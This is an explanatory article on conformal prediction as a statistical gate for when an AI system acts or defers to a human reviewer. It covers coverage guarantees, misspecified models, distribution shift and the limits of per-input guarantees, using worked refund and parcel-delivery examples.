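# Conformal prediction when the model is wrong, and its use in deciding when an AI system should act

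## How does a conformal gate decide whether an AI system acts?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the output of a predictive model into a set of possible answers. The user picks an error rate in advance, say 10 percent, and the method sizes the sets so that they contain the right answer at least 90 percent of the time on average. It works with any model and does not assume the model is correct. Engineers use these sets as gates for AI systems. The system carries out its answer when the set contains exactly one answer, and passes the case to a person when it contains several or none.

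### Why not go by the model's own confidence?

Most models already produce something that looks like a confidence level. A classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list, typically gives each label a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. A language model will give a percentage if asked. The obvious gate would let the system act whenever that number is above 90 percent.

But this number need not match how often the model is right. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) calls a classifier's probabilities a heuristic notion of uncertainty, since the model may have overfitted its training data and nobody has checked the probabilities against new cases. The gap can be large in current language models. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and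 colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model's stated chance of resolving a conjecture averaged 0.617, but the observed rate was 0.103.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy also appears in question answering, a less extreme test than open research problems. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an average stated confidence of about 98 on the answers it rated between 90 and 100, but about 82 percent of those answers were right. With a cutoff at 90, a gate would have allowed a wrong action nearly one time in five. Anthropic's Fable 5 had accuracy close to its stated confidence on clean inputs and was mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. The same cutoff can therefore produce different error rates for different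 models, and choosing a more accurate or newer model does not reliably fix this. Across 15 models and 200 questions, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

In the conjecture study, Khaitan and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were badly off, but more often than not they were higher for the problems it resolved than for those it did not. A conformal gate can still use the information in that ordering, because conformal prediction relies on how the probabilities rank cases and does not take them at face value. It uses labelled cases to find where the cutoff has to lie.

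The lack of usable confidence estimates was a problem before language models. In 1998 the leading classifiers included support-vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary that depends on only a few of the training examples. In *Learning by Transduction*, a 1998 conference paper that went online again in 2013, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (2013) observed that these machines predicted very well but gave no practicable estimate of how accurate a given prediction was. To get one, they added the new object to the training data twice, once under each possible label, and measured how odd the data looked each time. They tested this on handwritten digits from US postal data, telling 2s from 7s with 800 training examples and 100 test examples. An algorithm that chose its predictions to maximise confidence made five errors, while the ordinary support-vector machine made one. They therefore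 kept the machine's predictions and used their own procedure only to attach a confidence to each. Later versions also put a separate layer on top of an arbitrary predictor.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) trace the rest of the history in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer gathered the theory in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. Papadopoulos and colleagues had introduced split conformal prediction, the version that matters most for AI systems, in 2002. The original procedure may have to refit the model for every candidate answer to every new case, which is infeasible for a large neural network. Split conformal prediction, now the most widely used form, fits the model once and uses separate data to set the cutoff.

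### Split conformal prediction, step by step

An online retailer might use an AI assistant to sort refund requests. For each request, the assistant can approve the refund, decline it or ask the customer for documents. The right answer is the one an experienced reviewer would choose after reading the whole file.

The retailer trains a model on past requests and then freezes it. Given a request x, the model returns a probability p(y | x) for each of the three answers y.

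Next the retailer takes 99 further requests that played no part in the training and has reviewers settle the right answer to each. These form the calibration set. For every calibration case the retailer computes a nonconformity score, a number for how badly an answer fits an input according to the model. A common choice is

s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x).

At this stage only the right answer gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave it. A higher score means a worse fit. If the reviewers approved a request and the model had given approval a probability of 0.93, the score is 0.07. If they declined a request and the model had given declining a probability of only 0.20, the score is 0.80.

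Now comes the threshold. The retailer chooses a miscoverage level α, the share of cases in which the set may miss the right answer; here α = 0.10. It sorts the n = 99 calibration scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.90⌉ = 90,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.60.

The "+ 1" counts the new request as one more case alongside the 99, and it matters most when calibration data are scarce. The statistics blogger jjcherian gives an example with 100 calibration cases in *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?* A plain 90th percentile would be the 90th smallest score, and the sets would contain the right answer 90/101 of the time on average, or 89.1 percent. The conformal formula uses the 91st score instead, which raises this to 90.1 percent. With eight or fewer calibration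 cases and α = 0.10, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so no finite threshold works and the set has to contain every answer.

When a new request arrives, nobody knows the right answer, so the procedure scores all three candidates and keeps each one whose score is at or below the threshold:

C(x) = { y : s(x, y) ≤ 0.60 }.

With this score, the prediction set contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.40. The table shows three example requests. Each cell gives the model's probability, with the score in brackets.

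| Request | Approve | Decline | Ask for documents | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken kettle, photo attached, bought last week | 0.85 (0.15) | 0.05 (0.95) | 0.10 (0.90) | approve |
| Costly camera reported missing, no receipt | 0.07 (0.93) | 0.45 (0.55) | 0.48 (0.52) | decline, ask for documents |
| Gift voucher, part-used, paid in two currencies | 0.36 (0.64) | 0.33 (0.67) | 0.31 (0.69) | empty |

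The set for the kettle is a singleton, meaning it contains exactly one answer, and the set for the camera contains two. The set for the voucher is empty, even though one of the three answers must be right, because every candidate fits worse than the right answer did in 90 of the 99 calibration cases.

The threshold determines which of these outcomes can occur. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, a set can contain two answers only if the threshold is at least 0.50, and it can be empty only if the threshold is below two thirds. A sharper model whose 90th smallest calibration score was 0.30 would give the retailer only single-answer sets and empty sets.

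The choice of score affects the sets just as much, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call it the most important decision in applying the method. One popular alternative adds up the answers' probabilities, from most to least likely, until it reaches the right answer. In Angelopoulos and Bates's version, sets built on that score always contain at least one answer, so a gate that uses it never receives an empty set. For numerical predictions, the score can be the distance between forecast and outcome, which makes the set an interval around the forecast.

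### The guarantee

The guarantee requires one assumption about the data, that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. This means that reordering them in any way would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, and Angelopoulos and colleagues note that cases dealt from a shuffled pile are too. For example, if the retailer shuffles a month's requests, sends 99 of them to reviewers and runs the assistant on one more, the 100 cases are exchangeable. If the returns policy changes between January and July, 99 requests from January and one from July are generally not exchangeable.

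Write X for the new request, Y for its right answer and C(X) for the prediction set. Under exchangeability,

P( Y ∈ C(X) ) ≥ 1 − α.

Statisticians call this marginal coverage, meaning the probability that the set contains the truth, averaged over the draw of the calibration cases and over all new cases. If no two scores tie, this probability is exactly k/(n + 1), which for the retailer is 90/100, and it never exceeds 1 − α by more than 1/(n + 1). The guarantee holds with 99 calibration cases or a million, even if the model is poor, because the proof uses only the new score's rank among the calibration scores.

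The 90 percent figure describes the procedure over many uses, and a user who has seen the set may know better in a particular case. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) explains this in terms of betting. Before anyone has seen the data, 9 to 1 are fair odds that the set will contain the right answer (the paper uses 95 percent and 19 to 1). Someone who offered those odds may want to withdraw them after seeing the set. For example, an empty set is certainly wrong, and a set that lists every possible answer is certainly right.

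### From sets to actions

A gate adds a rule for using the set. The simplest rule is to act when the set contains exactly one answer, letting the system carry it out, and otherwise to defer, passing the case to a person or a safer fallback. Under this rule, the assistant refunds the kettle by itself and sends the camera and voucher cases to a reviewer.

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) applies it to conformal prediction for problems with two possible answers. The method accepts sets with one answer and rejects the rest for one of two reasons. A set with both answers signals ambiguity, since the model cannot tell them apart, and an empty set signals novelty, since neither answer resembles earlier examples. This distinction could help the reviewer,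 who gets a shortlist when the set has both answers and a warning when it is empty. But whether it is reliable depends on the score. A score of 1 − p(y | x) cannot separate an unfamiliar request from a familiar one whose answers are about equally probable. The voucher request, for example, received an empty set because the model spread its probability almost evenly over three answers, which can happen whether a request is unfamiliar or merely ambiguous.

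Each singleton saves a reviewer's time, so *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds a score that aims for as many singletons as possible, traded off against the average size of the sets, while keeping the coverage guarantee. Acting only on singletons is still a convention. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, separates the calibration, which determines which answers enter the set, from the policy, which assigns an action to each kind of set. The retailer could decide that a set containing "decline" and "ask for documents" should trigger a request for documents, because asking takes little effort and is easy to reverse, without changing the threshold.

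The set can be a singleton even when the model is unsure. On a fourth request, the model gives 0.42 to approving, 0.39 to declining and 0.19 to asking for documents. Only approving reaches the threshold of 0.40, so the set is a singleton and the assistant pays out, although the model gives the other two answers a combined probability of 0.58. If the model had given 0.40 to declining and 0.18 to asking for documents, the set would have contained both approving and declining, and the case would have gone to a reviewer.

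The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns a different event from the one the retailer worries about. It counts how often the set contains the right answer. When the camera's set contains the right answer, that is a success for coverage, though the assistant did nothing. The voucher's empty set is a failure for coverage, though no customer received a wrong decision. The costly event is a singleton with the wrong answer in it, and the retailer wants to know how often that happens among the requests on which the assistant acts:

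P( Y ∉ C(X) | C(X) is a singleton ).

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues identify this conditional probability as the quantity a user of such a rule needs. It is generally not equal to α, and coverage does not determine it. Zwart shows that two gates with similar coverage can differ in how often they act, defer and act wrongly, because the threshold fixes the total number of misses while the mix of incoming cases determines how many of them are empty sets and how many are wrong singletons.

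A bound that Gammerman and colleagues proved in 1998 has the same gap. Under this bound, at most a share ε of all predictions are both wrong and made with confidence of at least 1 − ε. The share is of all predictions, including those made with little confidence, so if confident predictions are rare, their error rate can be far higher than ε.

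## What does the coverage guarantee still promise when the model is wrong?

The rank argument behind the guarantee takes four steps, and none of them uses how well the model fits.

With the model held fixed, let S₁, …, Sₙ be the scores of the right answers in the n calibration cases. The right answer in the new case is not yet known, but it also has a score, Sₙ₊₁, and the prediction set contains that answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is at or below the threshold.

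1. One frozen model and one formula produce all n + 1 scores, so if the cases are exchangeable, the scores are exchangeable as well.
2. Suppose no two scores tie, and line them up from smallest to largest. Every order is equally likely, so Sₙ₊₁ has the same probability, 1/(n + 1), of landing in each of the n + 1 places.
3. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score. Sₙ₊₁ is at or below it exactly when Sₙ₊₁ lands in place k or lower, which has probability k/(n + 1).
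4. Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, and rounding up adds less than one,

1 − α ≤ P( Y ∈ C(X) ) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With four calibration cases and α = 0.20, for example, k is 4 and the threshold is the largest of the four scores. The set misses the right answer only if the new score is the highest of the five, which happens one time in five even if the model's probabilities come from a random number generator.

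Ties between scores change only the upper bound. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it grows by the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores. In an extreme case, a model gives each of the retailer's three answers a probability of one third on every refund request. Every score and the threshold are then 2/3, so every set contains all three answers. Coverage is 100 percent, and the assistant never acts.

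When ties are rare, good and bad models have nearly the same coverage, but a model that fits poorly gives larger prediction sets. For numerical predictions, these sets can even be infinite.

The proof requires that nobody used the calibration cases to build the model. If the retailer calibrated on its training requests, the scores would tend to be too low because the model had already adapted to those requests, and the threshold would then be too low for new ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a less obvious version of this mistake as an exercise, in which someone picks whichever of two finished models has the smaller error on the calibration set, then computes the threshold from the same set. The guarantee no longer holds, because the model was chosen for its small error on the calibration cases and not on the new one. A team that tests several models on its calibration data and deploys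 the best one loses the guarantee in the same way.

### Where a model-based interval can fail

Bayesian statistics also produces sets with a percentage attached, called credible sets. The analyst writes down assumptions about the unknown quantity and the noise, updates them on the data, and takes a region that holds, say, 90 percent of the resulting probability. That 90 percent comes from the model.

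Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, study a search method that uses a Bayesian model to choose the next experiment, such as which molecule to test. Analysts in that field commonly assume that the unknown function is smooth, which works badly if it has jumps. They also commonly assume that the noise is normal and equally strong everywhere, often because it is convenient. When such assumptions are wrong, outcomes can fall outside a 90 percent credible set much more than 10 percent of the time, even if the analyst has computed the set correctly. Stanton and colleagues prefer conformal prediction because wrong assumptions then lead to wider sets rather than lost coverage.

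Suppose the retailer also forecasts how many days a parcel will take. Half the parcels are domestic and half go abroad. The forecasts are right on average, and their errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 day for domestic parcels and 3 days for foreign ones. An analyst who assumes a standard deviation of 1 day everywhere reports the forecast plus or minus 1.64 days as a 90 percent interval. That interval contains the true delivery time for 90 percent of domestic parcels but only 42 percent of foreign ones, or 66 percent overall. If the retailer instead calibrates on a large random mix of parcels, the interval widens to plus or minus 3.85 days and overall coverage is 90 percent.

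Some wrong assumptions do less damage. If the analyst had estimated a single standard deviation from all the parcels together, it would have been 2.24 days, and the 90 percent interval would have covered 89 percent. But the analyst can't tell from the model-based percentage which case applies.

Simulations show the same stability for conformal sets. In *Conformal Prediction for Compositional Data*, Amaral, Cabezas and colleagues (2025) tested Dirichlet regression, a standard model for outcomes that are shares of a whole, such as the fractions of a night spent in different stages of sleep. They fitted it to data that followed the model and to data that did not, with 1,000 repetitions per scenario and a target coverage of 90 percent. For one of their methods, coverage ranged from 88.8 to 92.1 percent across scenarios when the model was right and from 89.6 to 91.6 percent when it was wrong.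 Chance alone moves such a figure by about one percentage point with 1,000 repetitions, so there is no sign that the wrong model reduced coverage.

The size of the sets is harder to interpret. In one group of wrong-model scenarios, the data came from a mixture of two Dirichlet distributions. At low noise, the sets filled between 33 and 41 percent of the space of possible outcomes, compared with about 5 percent in the simplest right-model scenario. Amaral and colleagues attribute the increase to the more complex data. The wrong model probably caused some of it too, since a model with both components could have produced a small region around each, but the simulations do not separate the effect of the model from that of the data. In another wrong-model scenario, where the data came from a logistic-normal distribution, the sets hardly grew.

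### A wrong model and the wrong data

"The model is wrong" can mean two things, and the guarantee covers only one of them. A model is misspecified if it cannot represent, or does not match, the process that produced the data, for example because it assumes equal noise for all parcels. Marginal coverage still holds under misspecification because the proof works for any scores.

If the calibration cases and the new case are not exchangeable, the proof fails at its second step, because the new score is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Suppose the retailer has only ever shipped domestically. Its model fits those parcels perfectly, and calibration gives an interval of plus or minus 1.64 days. When the retailer starts shipping abroad, the interval covers only 42 percent of the foreign parcels, and the retailer could not have detected the problem from the calibration data.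 This is distribution shift, where deployment cases come from a different distribution than the calibration cases. By contrast, even a model with a plainly false noise assumption gets 90 percent coverage when the data are exchangeable.

In practice, misspecification and non-exchangeable data often occur together. Stanton and colleagues ran their search method on two artificial test functions with 20 input variables. Credible sets had reasonable coverage on a random held-out part of the initial data, but their coverage varied widely on the points the search selected next. The search moves away from its starting data to find better outcomes, so these points were not exchangeable with the earlier ones. We therefore cannot tell from this experiment how much of the failure was due to misspecification. The conformal version reweighted the earlier data to account for the move, and its coverage stayed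 close to the target on both kinds of points. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee does not extend to data gathered this way, so this result is empirical.

### What a wrong model costs

The 3.85-day interval covers 90 percent of all parcels, but that average hides a large difference between the two halves. Its half-width h solves

½ · P( |Z| ≤ h ) + ½ · P( |Z| ≤ h/3 ) = 0.90,

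where Z is a standard normal variable. At h = 3.85 the first probability is above 99.9 percent and the second is about 80 percent. Domestic customers get an interval far wider than they need. Foreign customers get one that fails twice as often as advertised, and nearly all the misses are theirs.

This problem gets worse if the retailer lets its assistant promise a delivery date only when the interval is short enough. Every parcel has an interval of the same length, so the assistant will promise a date for all of them or for none.

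The effect can be larger in real data. In *Distributional conformal prediction*, Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2019) built 90 percent conformal intervals around a predicted mean for daily stock returns. Coverage could fall to around 50 percent when volatility was high. They point out that volatility tends to be high during crises, when accurate risk assessments matter most.

A classifier can fail without any sign of it in the coverage. Suppose the retailer screens refund requests for fraud, and 92 percent of them are honest. Its model gives every request the same probabilities, 0.95 for "honest" and 0.05 for "fraudulent". The score is again 1 minus the probability of the true label, so an honest calibration case scores 0.05 and a fraudulent one 0.95. With 9,999 calibration cases and α = 0.10, the threshold is the 9,000th smallest score. About 9,200 of the cases are honest, so the threshold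 is 0.05.

Every prediction set now contains only "honest". Because each set has just one label, the gate always acts, and it approves every request. Coverage is 92 percent, above the target, and the error rate among actions is 8 percent. But the gate misses every fraud, with coverage of 100 percent for honest requests and zero for fraudulent ones.

The extra two points of coverage come from ties. Thousands of honest requests have a score of exactly 0.05, so the threshold must include all of them or none, and coverage cannot settle at 90 percent. Checking the model's average confidence would also have raised little concern, because 0.95 is only three points from the true share of honest requests. The model has no information about which requests are fraudulent, and moving the threshold cannot supply it. Below 0.05 every set is empty, from 0.05 up to just under 0.95 every set is {honest},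 and from 0.95 upwards every set contains both answers, so the gate can only approve everything or send everything to a reviewer.

### More data does not even out the coverage

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, prove that in general these gaps do not close as data accumulate. They study conditional coverage, the probability that the set contains the truth for cases with a particular input x. Their theorem applies to numerical predictions where the score is the distance between forecast and outcome.

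As the training data grow, the fitted model m̂ settles on some limit m. If the model is misspecified, m differs from the true average outcome, however much data there is. A straight line fitted to a curve, for example, converges to the best straight line. The half-width of the interval settles too, on the value q that 90 percent of all errors |Y − m(X)| stay within (taking α = 0.10). Conditional coverage then converges to

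η(x) = P( |Y − m(X)| ≤ q | X = x ).

The gap between actual conditional coverage and this limit is, at every x, at most

18Mζ + 4ρ + exp(−2M₀²nζ²).

Here ζ is a bound on how far m̂ still is from m, and ρ is the probability that the distance exceeds ζ. M is the largest value of the noise density, M₀ is a lower bound on the density of the errors near q, and n is the number of calibration cases. The overall bound holds once the training set is large enough, and it shrinks to zero as the training set grows, provided the calibration set grows fast enough too. But it limits only the distance between coverage and η(x), which need not equal 90 percent, so with more data coverage approaches a value that may be far from the target.

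The parcel example illustrates this limit. In each row of the table, half the parcels are domestic and half are foreign, and the retailer has unlimited data. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 day unless the row gives another value.

| What the forecasts get wrong | Half-width in days | Coverage, domestic | Coverage, foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.64 | 90% | 90% |
| One day too late for domestic parcels, one day too early for foreign | 2.28 | 90% | 90% |
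| Right for domestic parcels, two days too early for foreign | 2.86 | 99.6% | 80.4% |
| Right on average, but foreign errors have a standard deviation of 3 days and the score ignores this | 3.85 | over 99.9% | 80% |

All four rows have the same marginal coverage, so the retailer cannot tell from that figure which row describes its situation. The second row also shows that a misspecified model need not produce uneven coverage. The forecasts in that row are wrong for every parcel, but the errors are equally large in both halves, so the only effect is a wider interval. Coverage becomes uneven when the errors are larger for some inputs than for others and the score does not adjust for the difference.

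Zhou and colleagues plot the limit for a straight-line model in four settings. In three, the true relationship is a straight line but the noise varies with the input, and in the fourth, the relationship is a sine curve with constant noise. The plots show that the limit can be far from the target both when the noise varies and when the true relationship is curved.

The same pattern appears in records of hourly bicycle rentals (10,886 observations). Intervals of constant width had close to the intended coverage on average but fell clearly short during the commuting peaks, when demand is hardest to predict. Two methods that let the width vary with the input reduced the shortfall. More rental records would mainly have made the estimate of the constant width more precise. The value that estimate approaches as data grows changes only if the model or the score changes.

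### What a correct model adds

If the model is right, the guarantee can become much stronger. Chernozhukov and colleagues use a model that predicts the whole distribution of the outcome. Let F̂(y | x) be the predicted probability that the outcome is at most y, given the input x. Their basic score is

s(x, y) = | F̂(y | x) − ½ |,

which measures how far into either tail of the predicted distribution the outcome falls. If the predicted distribution is correct, F̂(Y | X) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, whatever the input. A score above 0.45 is then a one-in-ten event for every parcel, domestic or foreign, and a single threshold works for both.

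For the retailer, this gives intervals of plus or minus 1.64 days for domestic parcels and 4.93 days for foreign ones. Coverage is now 90 percent for both kinds, and the average half-width falls from 3.85 to 3.29 days. A gate can also use the length of the interval, because it now differs between domestic and foreign parcels.

Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that conditional coverage approaches the target as the data grow, provided the estimated distribution converges to the true one. Even if it does not converge, marginal coverage holds exactly at any sample size, as long as the data are exchangeable. An analyst who reads the 5th and 95th percentiles directly off a misspecified model has neither guarantee. The conditional result applies only to distributions the model can learn, because no useful method can ensure conditional coverage for every distribution.

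A conformal method can build its score from a Bayesian model's predicted probability density. Stanton and colleagues note, citing earlier work by Peter Hoff, that if the model is correct, no other sets with valid coverage are smaller than the ones this method produces, on average over the analyst's prior assumptions. If the model is wrong, the sets may be larger than necessary, but they keep their marginal coverage.

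However, small sets and even coverage are different goals, and with some scores a correct model does not achieve both. In the parcel example with unequal noise, the forecast of the average was right, but coverage was uneven because the score ignored the difference in noise.

The same thing can happen with the refund assistant. Suppose the probabilities of 0.42, 0.39 and 0.19 that led it to approve the fourth request are exactly right. The set then contains the right answer with probability 0.42, and the assistant acts on it anyway. If the set were built by adding answers until their probabilities totaled at least 0.90, it would include all three, and the assistant would send the request to a reviewer, along with more of the other requests.

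## What does the guarantee average over, and can it hold for a single case?

The guarantee's 90 percent is an average over the calibration sets the retailer might have drawn and the requests that might come in afterwards. But the retailer has only one calibration set, and each customer cares about one request.

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this complaint in a series of blog posts. Jessica Hullman, in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, summarises his argument that users want a guarantee for the input in front of them, which no method can give without assumptions about the data. They would also need a very large calibration set to be confident in the particular rule they ended up with. John Cherian replied to Recht that these are two separate problems. More calibration data solves the problem of the particular rule, but no amount of data can give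 a guarantee for a single input unless the user assumes something about the process that produced that input.

### One calibration set

Once the retailer has set its threshold at 0.60, the rule it deploys has a fixed coverage, which is the share of all future requests whose right answer scores 0.60 or less. This is called calibration-conditional coverage. Nobody knows its value, which depends on which 99 requests the reviewers got. If those requests were unusually easy, their scores were low, so the threshold is too low and coverage is below 90 percent.

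We can work out how much it varies from one calibration set to another, provided the scores are independent draws from one source and never tie. Replace each score by its percentile, the share of all right-answer scores at or below it. Percentiles of independent draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model. The percentile of the threshold is its coverage. Since the threshold is the k-th smallest of n calibration scores, its coverage behaves like the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, which follows a Beta distribution:

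coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

Across calibration sets, coverage has mean k/(n + 1), as in the marginal guarantee, and variance k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)). For the retailer, with n = 99 and k = 90, the mean is 90 percent and the standard deviation is 3 percentage points. About 46 percent of possible calibration sets would give it coverage below 90 percent, and 6 percent would give it coverage below 85 percent. The table gives the same quantities for other calibration set sizes, all with α = 0.10.

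| Calibration cases | Score used as threshold | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 90% | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th | 8.3 points | 35% | 20% |
| 100 | 91st | 3.0 points | 45% | 5.5% |
| 200 | 181st | 2.1 points | 47% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 0.9 points | 48% | under 0.001% |

More calibration data makes shortfalls in coverage smaller but not rarer. When calibration sets are large, coverage is slightly below the target for about half of the sets and slightly above it for the rest.

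For large n the standard deviation is roughly √(α(1 − α)/n), so halving it takes four times as many cases. Cherian points out that no other way of estimating the threshold from the same scores converges at a faster rate. At n = 100, he notes, the "+ 1" in the conformal formula raises average coverage by one point, while sampling error moves coverage by three points in either direction. He concedes that the exact guarantee comes from a correction much smaller than the sampling error. He thinks the real contribution of split conformal prediction is the choice of score and the use of held-out data.

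### Asking for high probability instead of an average

The retailer can ask for something stronger than an average. It chooses a second number δ, the risk it accepts of having drawn a bad calibration set, and requires that

P( coverage of the deployed rule ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the outer probability is over calibration sets. Zwart calls his procedure for this the Small-Sample Beta Correction. It goes through the sorted calibration scores and picks the lowest one that satisfies the requirement under the Beta law. With 99 cases and α = δ = 0.10, the retailer would use the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th. Its coverage would then be at least 90 percent with a probability of 94 percent. The 93rd score would give only 88 percent, which is not enough.

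With too few calibration cases, even a threshold set at the largest calibration score may not meet the requirement. With n cases, the coverage of that threshold falls below 1 − α with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, which must be at most δ. For α = δ = 0.10, this takes at least 22 calibration cases, compared with nine for the ordinary guarantee.

Zwart tested the correction in a simulation with a million calibration draws for each setting. One setting used 100 calibration cases and a window of 100 further cases, and he counted a run as a miss if fewer than 90 of the window's 100 sets contained the right answer. With the uncorrected threshold, the 91st-smallest calibration score, 40.75% of runs were misses. A version of the correction that also allows for random variation within the window used the 95th-smallest score and reduced misses to 9.60%, close to his 10% target. An older correction, based on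 a worst-case inequality, used the largest score and reduced them to 0.04%.

Calibration luck matters less than the figure of 0.4075 suggests. A threshold with true coverage of exactly 90 percent would also cover fewer than 90 cases in about 42 percent of such windows, because 100 cases often contain 11 or more misses by chance. Calibration luck mainly makes the bad windows worse, by raising the standard deviation of the number of covered cases from 3.0 to about 4.2. A user who needs at least 90 of 100 cases covered in most windows therefore needs a coverage target above 90 percent, however well the threshold is estimated.

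The margin makes the sets larger. Zwart also compared the methods on Tox21, a collection of chemicals tested for twelve kinds of toxic effect, where each set can contain "toxic", "not toxic", both or neither. The average set had 1.41 labels without a correction, 1.54 with Zwart's and 1.78 with the older one. Sets with exactly one label were less common with Zwart's correction and rarest with the older one, so a gate that acts only on those sets would defer more often with either correction.

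In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual theory gives false comfort in medicine, where labelled cases are scarce. They say that the guarantee, often advertised as holding for a calibration set of any size, is an average that describes a clinic that recalibrates on fresh cases before each round of use. Real clinics calibrate once or rarely. They trained a classifier to distinguish nine tissue types in colon images, then calibrated it many times on small sets. With 10 images per set and a target of 90 percent, 19 percent of the calibrations gave coverage below 85 percent, close to the 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7 percent, that the Beta law predicts. By 200 images per set, these shortfalls had disappeared, although the law still predicts them in about 1.5 percent of calibrations.

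They also argue that the high-probability guarantees become useful only with very large calibration sets. Whether that is true depends on how much of a shortfall in coverage a clinic can tolerate. With 100 calibration cases and no correction, the clinic can be about 94 percent sure that coverage is at least 85 percent. To be 90 percent sure that coverage is at least 89 percent, it would need roughly 1,500 cases, which may well be more than it can collect for a rare disease.

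### Why no method can cover every input

With a very large calibration set, overall coverage is close to 90 percent, but it can still be higher for some requests than for others. In the parcel example from the previous section, domestic customers had nearly full coverage and foreign customers had 80 percent, even with unlimited data.

The retailer would prefer a guarantee at every input x:

P( Y ∈ C(X) | X = x ) ≥ 1 − α.

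In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2021), Barber, Candès and colleagues explain the difference with the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Ranges with 95 percent marginal coverage could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage for older patients is high enough to make up for it. Coverage of 95 percent at every input would rule this out.

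Vovk, and also Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage at each individual input for every possible distribution. The version in Barber and colleagues' later paper is for numerical predictions. If a method has 1 − α coverage at almost every input under every distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly. For a continuous input, such as a parcel's weight, this includes almost every value.

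The method cannot rule out something strange happening at an input it has never seen, such as a parcel that weighs 2.3417 kg.

1. Choose a range of weights around 2.3417 kg so narrow that the retailer's past parcels almost certainly include none in it. Weight is continuous, so such a range always exists.
2. Imagine a second world that matches the real one in every respect except that parcels in this range take 300 days to arrive.
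3. The retailer's records would almost always look the same in both worlds, so the method would report the same interval for the new parcel.
4. In the second world, the interval has to contain 300 days with a probability of at least 90 percent. In the real world it must therefore contain 300 days with practically the same probability.
5. Any other number of days would have worked as well as 300. The interval must contain each of them about 90 percent of the time, so its average length is infinite.

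The same reasoning applies to the refund assistant if customers write in free text, because practically every request is new. Each of the three answers would have to be in the set about 90 percent of the time, even for the broken kettle. On average, a set could then be missing at most 0.3 answers. A set with only one answer is missing two, so at most about 15 percent of the sets could be that small. The assistant would rarely act, and whether it did would have little to do with how easy the request was.

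One method that satisfies the definition returns, at random, every possible answer 90% of the time and an empty set the other 10%. Barber and colleagues mention this kind of solution and note that it reveals nothing about the data.

The retailer can get around the theorem in two ways. If the same input recurs often, it can collect calibration cases for that exact input. Otherwise it can assume that parcels of similar weight have similar delivery times, which excludes the second world in step 2. Under smoothness assumptions like this one, existing methods reach conditional coverage, but only in the limit of unlimited data. The retailer would also be relying again on an assumption about how the data arise, which conformal prediction was meant to avoid.

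### Every group above a minimum size

Perhaps the retailer could settle for 90 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least 10 percent of parcels. Barber and colleagues show that this is possible, but that it requires prediction sets almost as large as one would fear.

The simple way to guarantee coverage in every group is to lower the overall miscoverage level. If at most 1 percent of all parcels are misses, then even if every miss falls in one group containing 10 percent of the parcels, the miss rate in that group is at most 10 percent. To keep the miss rate in every group at or below α, the overall level has to be α times the smallest group's share. Barber and colleagues use α = 0.05 and a minimum share of 10 percent, so the prediction sets need 99.5 percent coverage overall to get 95 percent in every group.

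In the parcel example, raising overall coverage from 90 to 99 percent widens the interval from plus or minus 3.85 days to plus or minus 6.98 days. For the refund assistant, the same change raises the threshold to the largest of its 99 calibration scores.

Their main theorem is that no method does essentially better, as measured by the expected length of the intervals. The guarantee must hold even for groups that nobody would name, such as an arbitrary collection of narrow weight ranges that together hold 10 percent of the parcels. To protect all such groups at once, a method has to allow for the possibility that all its misses fall in a single group.

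A patient does not need the guarantee to hold for arbitrary groups of dissimilar people. Barber and colleagues therefore also study restricted families of groups, such as all patients within some distance of a given patient, and construct a version of split conformal prediction for them. How large the prediction sets must be then depends on how complex the family is.

### Separate thresholds

The task is much easier if the retailer names a few groups in advance. It sorts the calibration parcels into domestic and foreign, computes a threshold for each group, and uses the one that matches the new parcel. The rank argument now applies within each group, so each has at least 90 percent coverage. With plenty of data, this gives the same intervals as the correct model of the whole distribution did in the previous section, plus or minus 1.64 days for domestic parcels and 4.93 for foreign ones. The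 forecast needs no information about the noise here, because the retailer knows which parcels go abroad.

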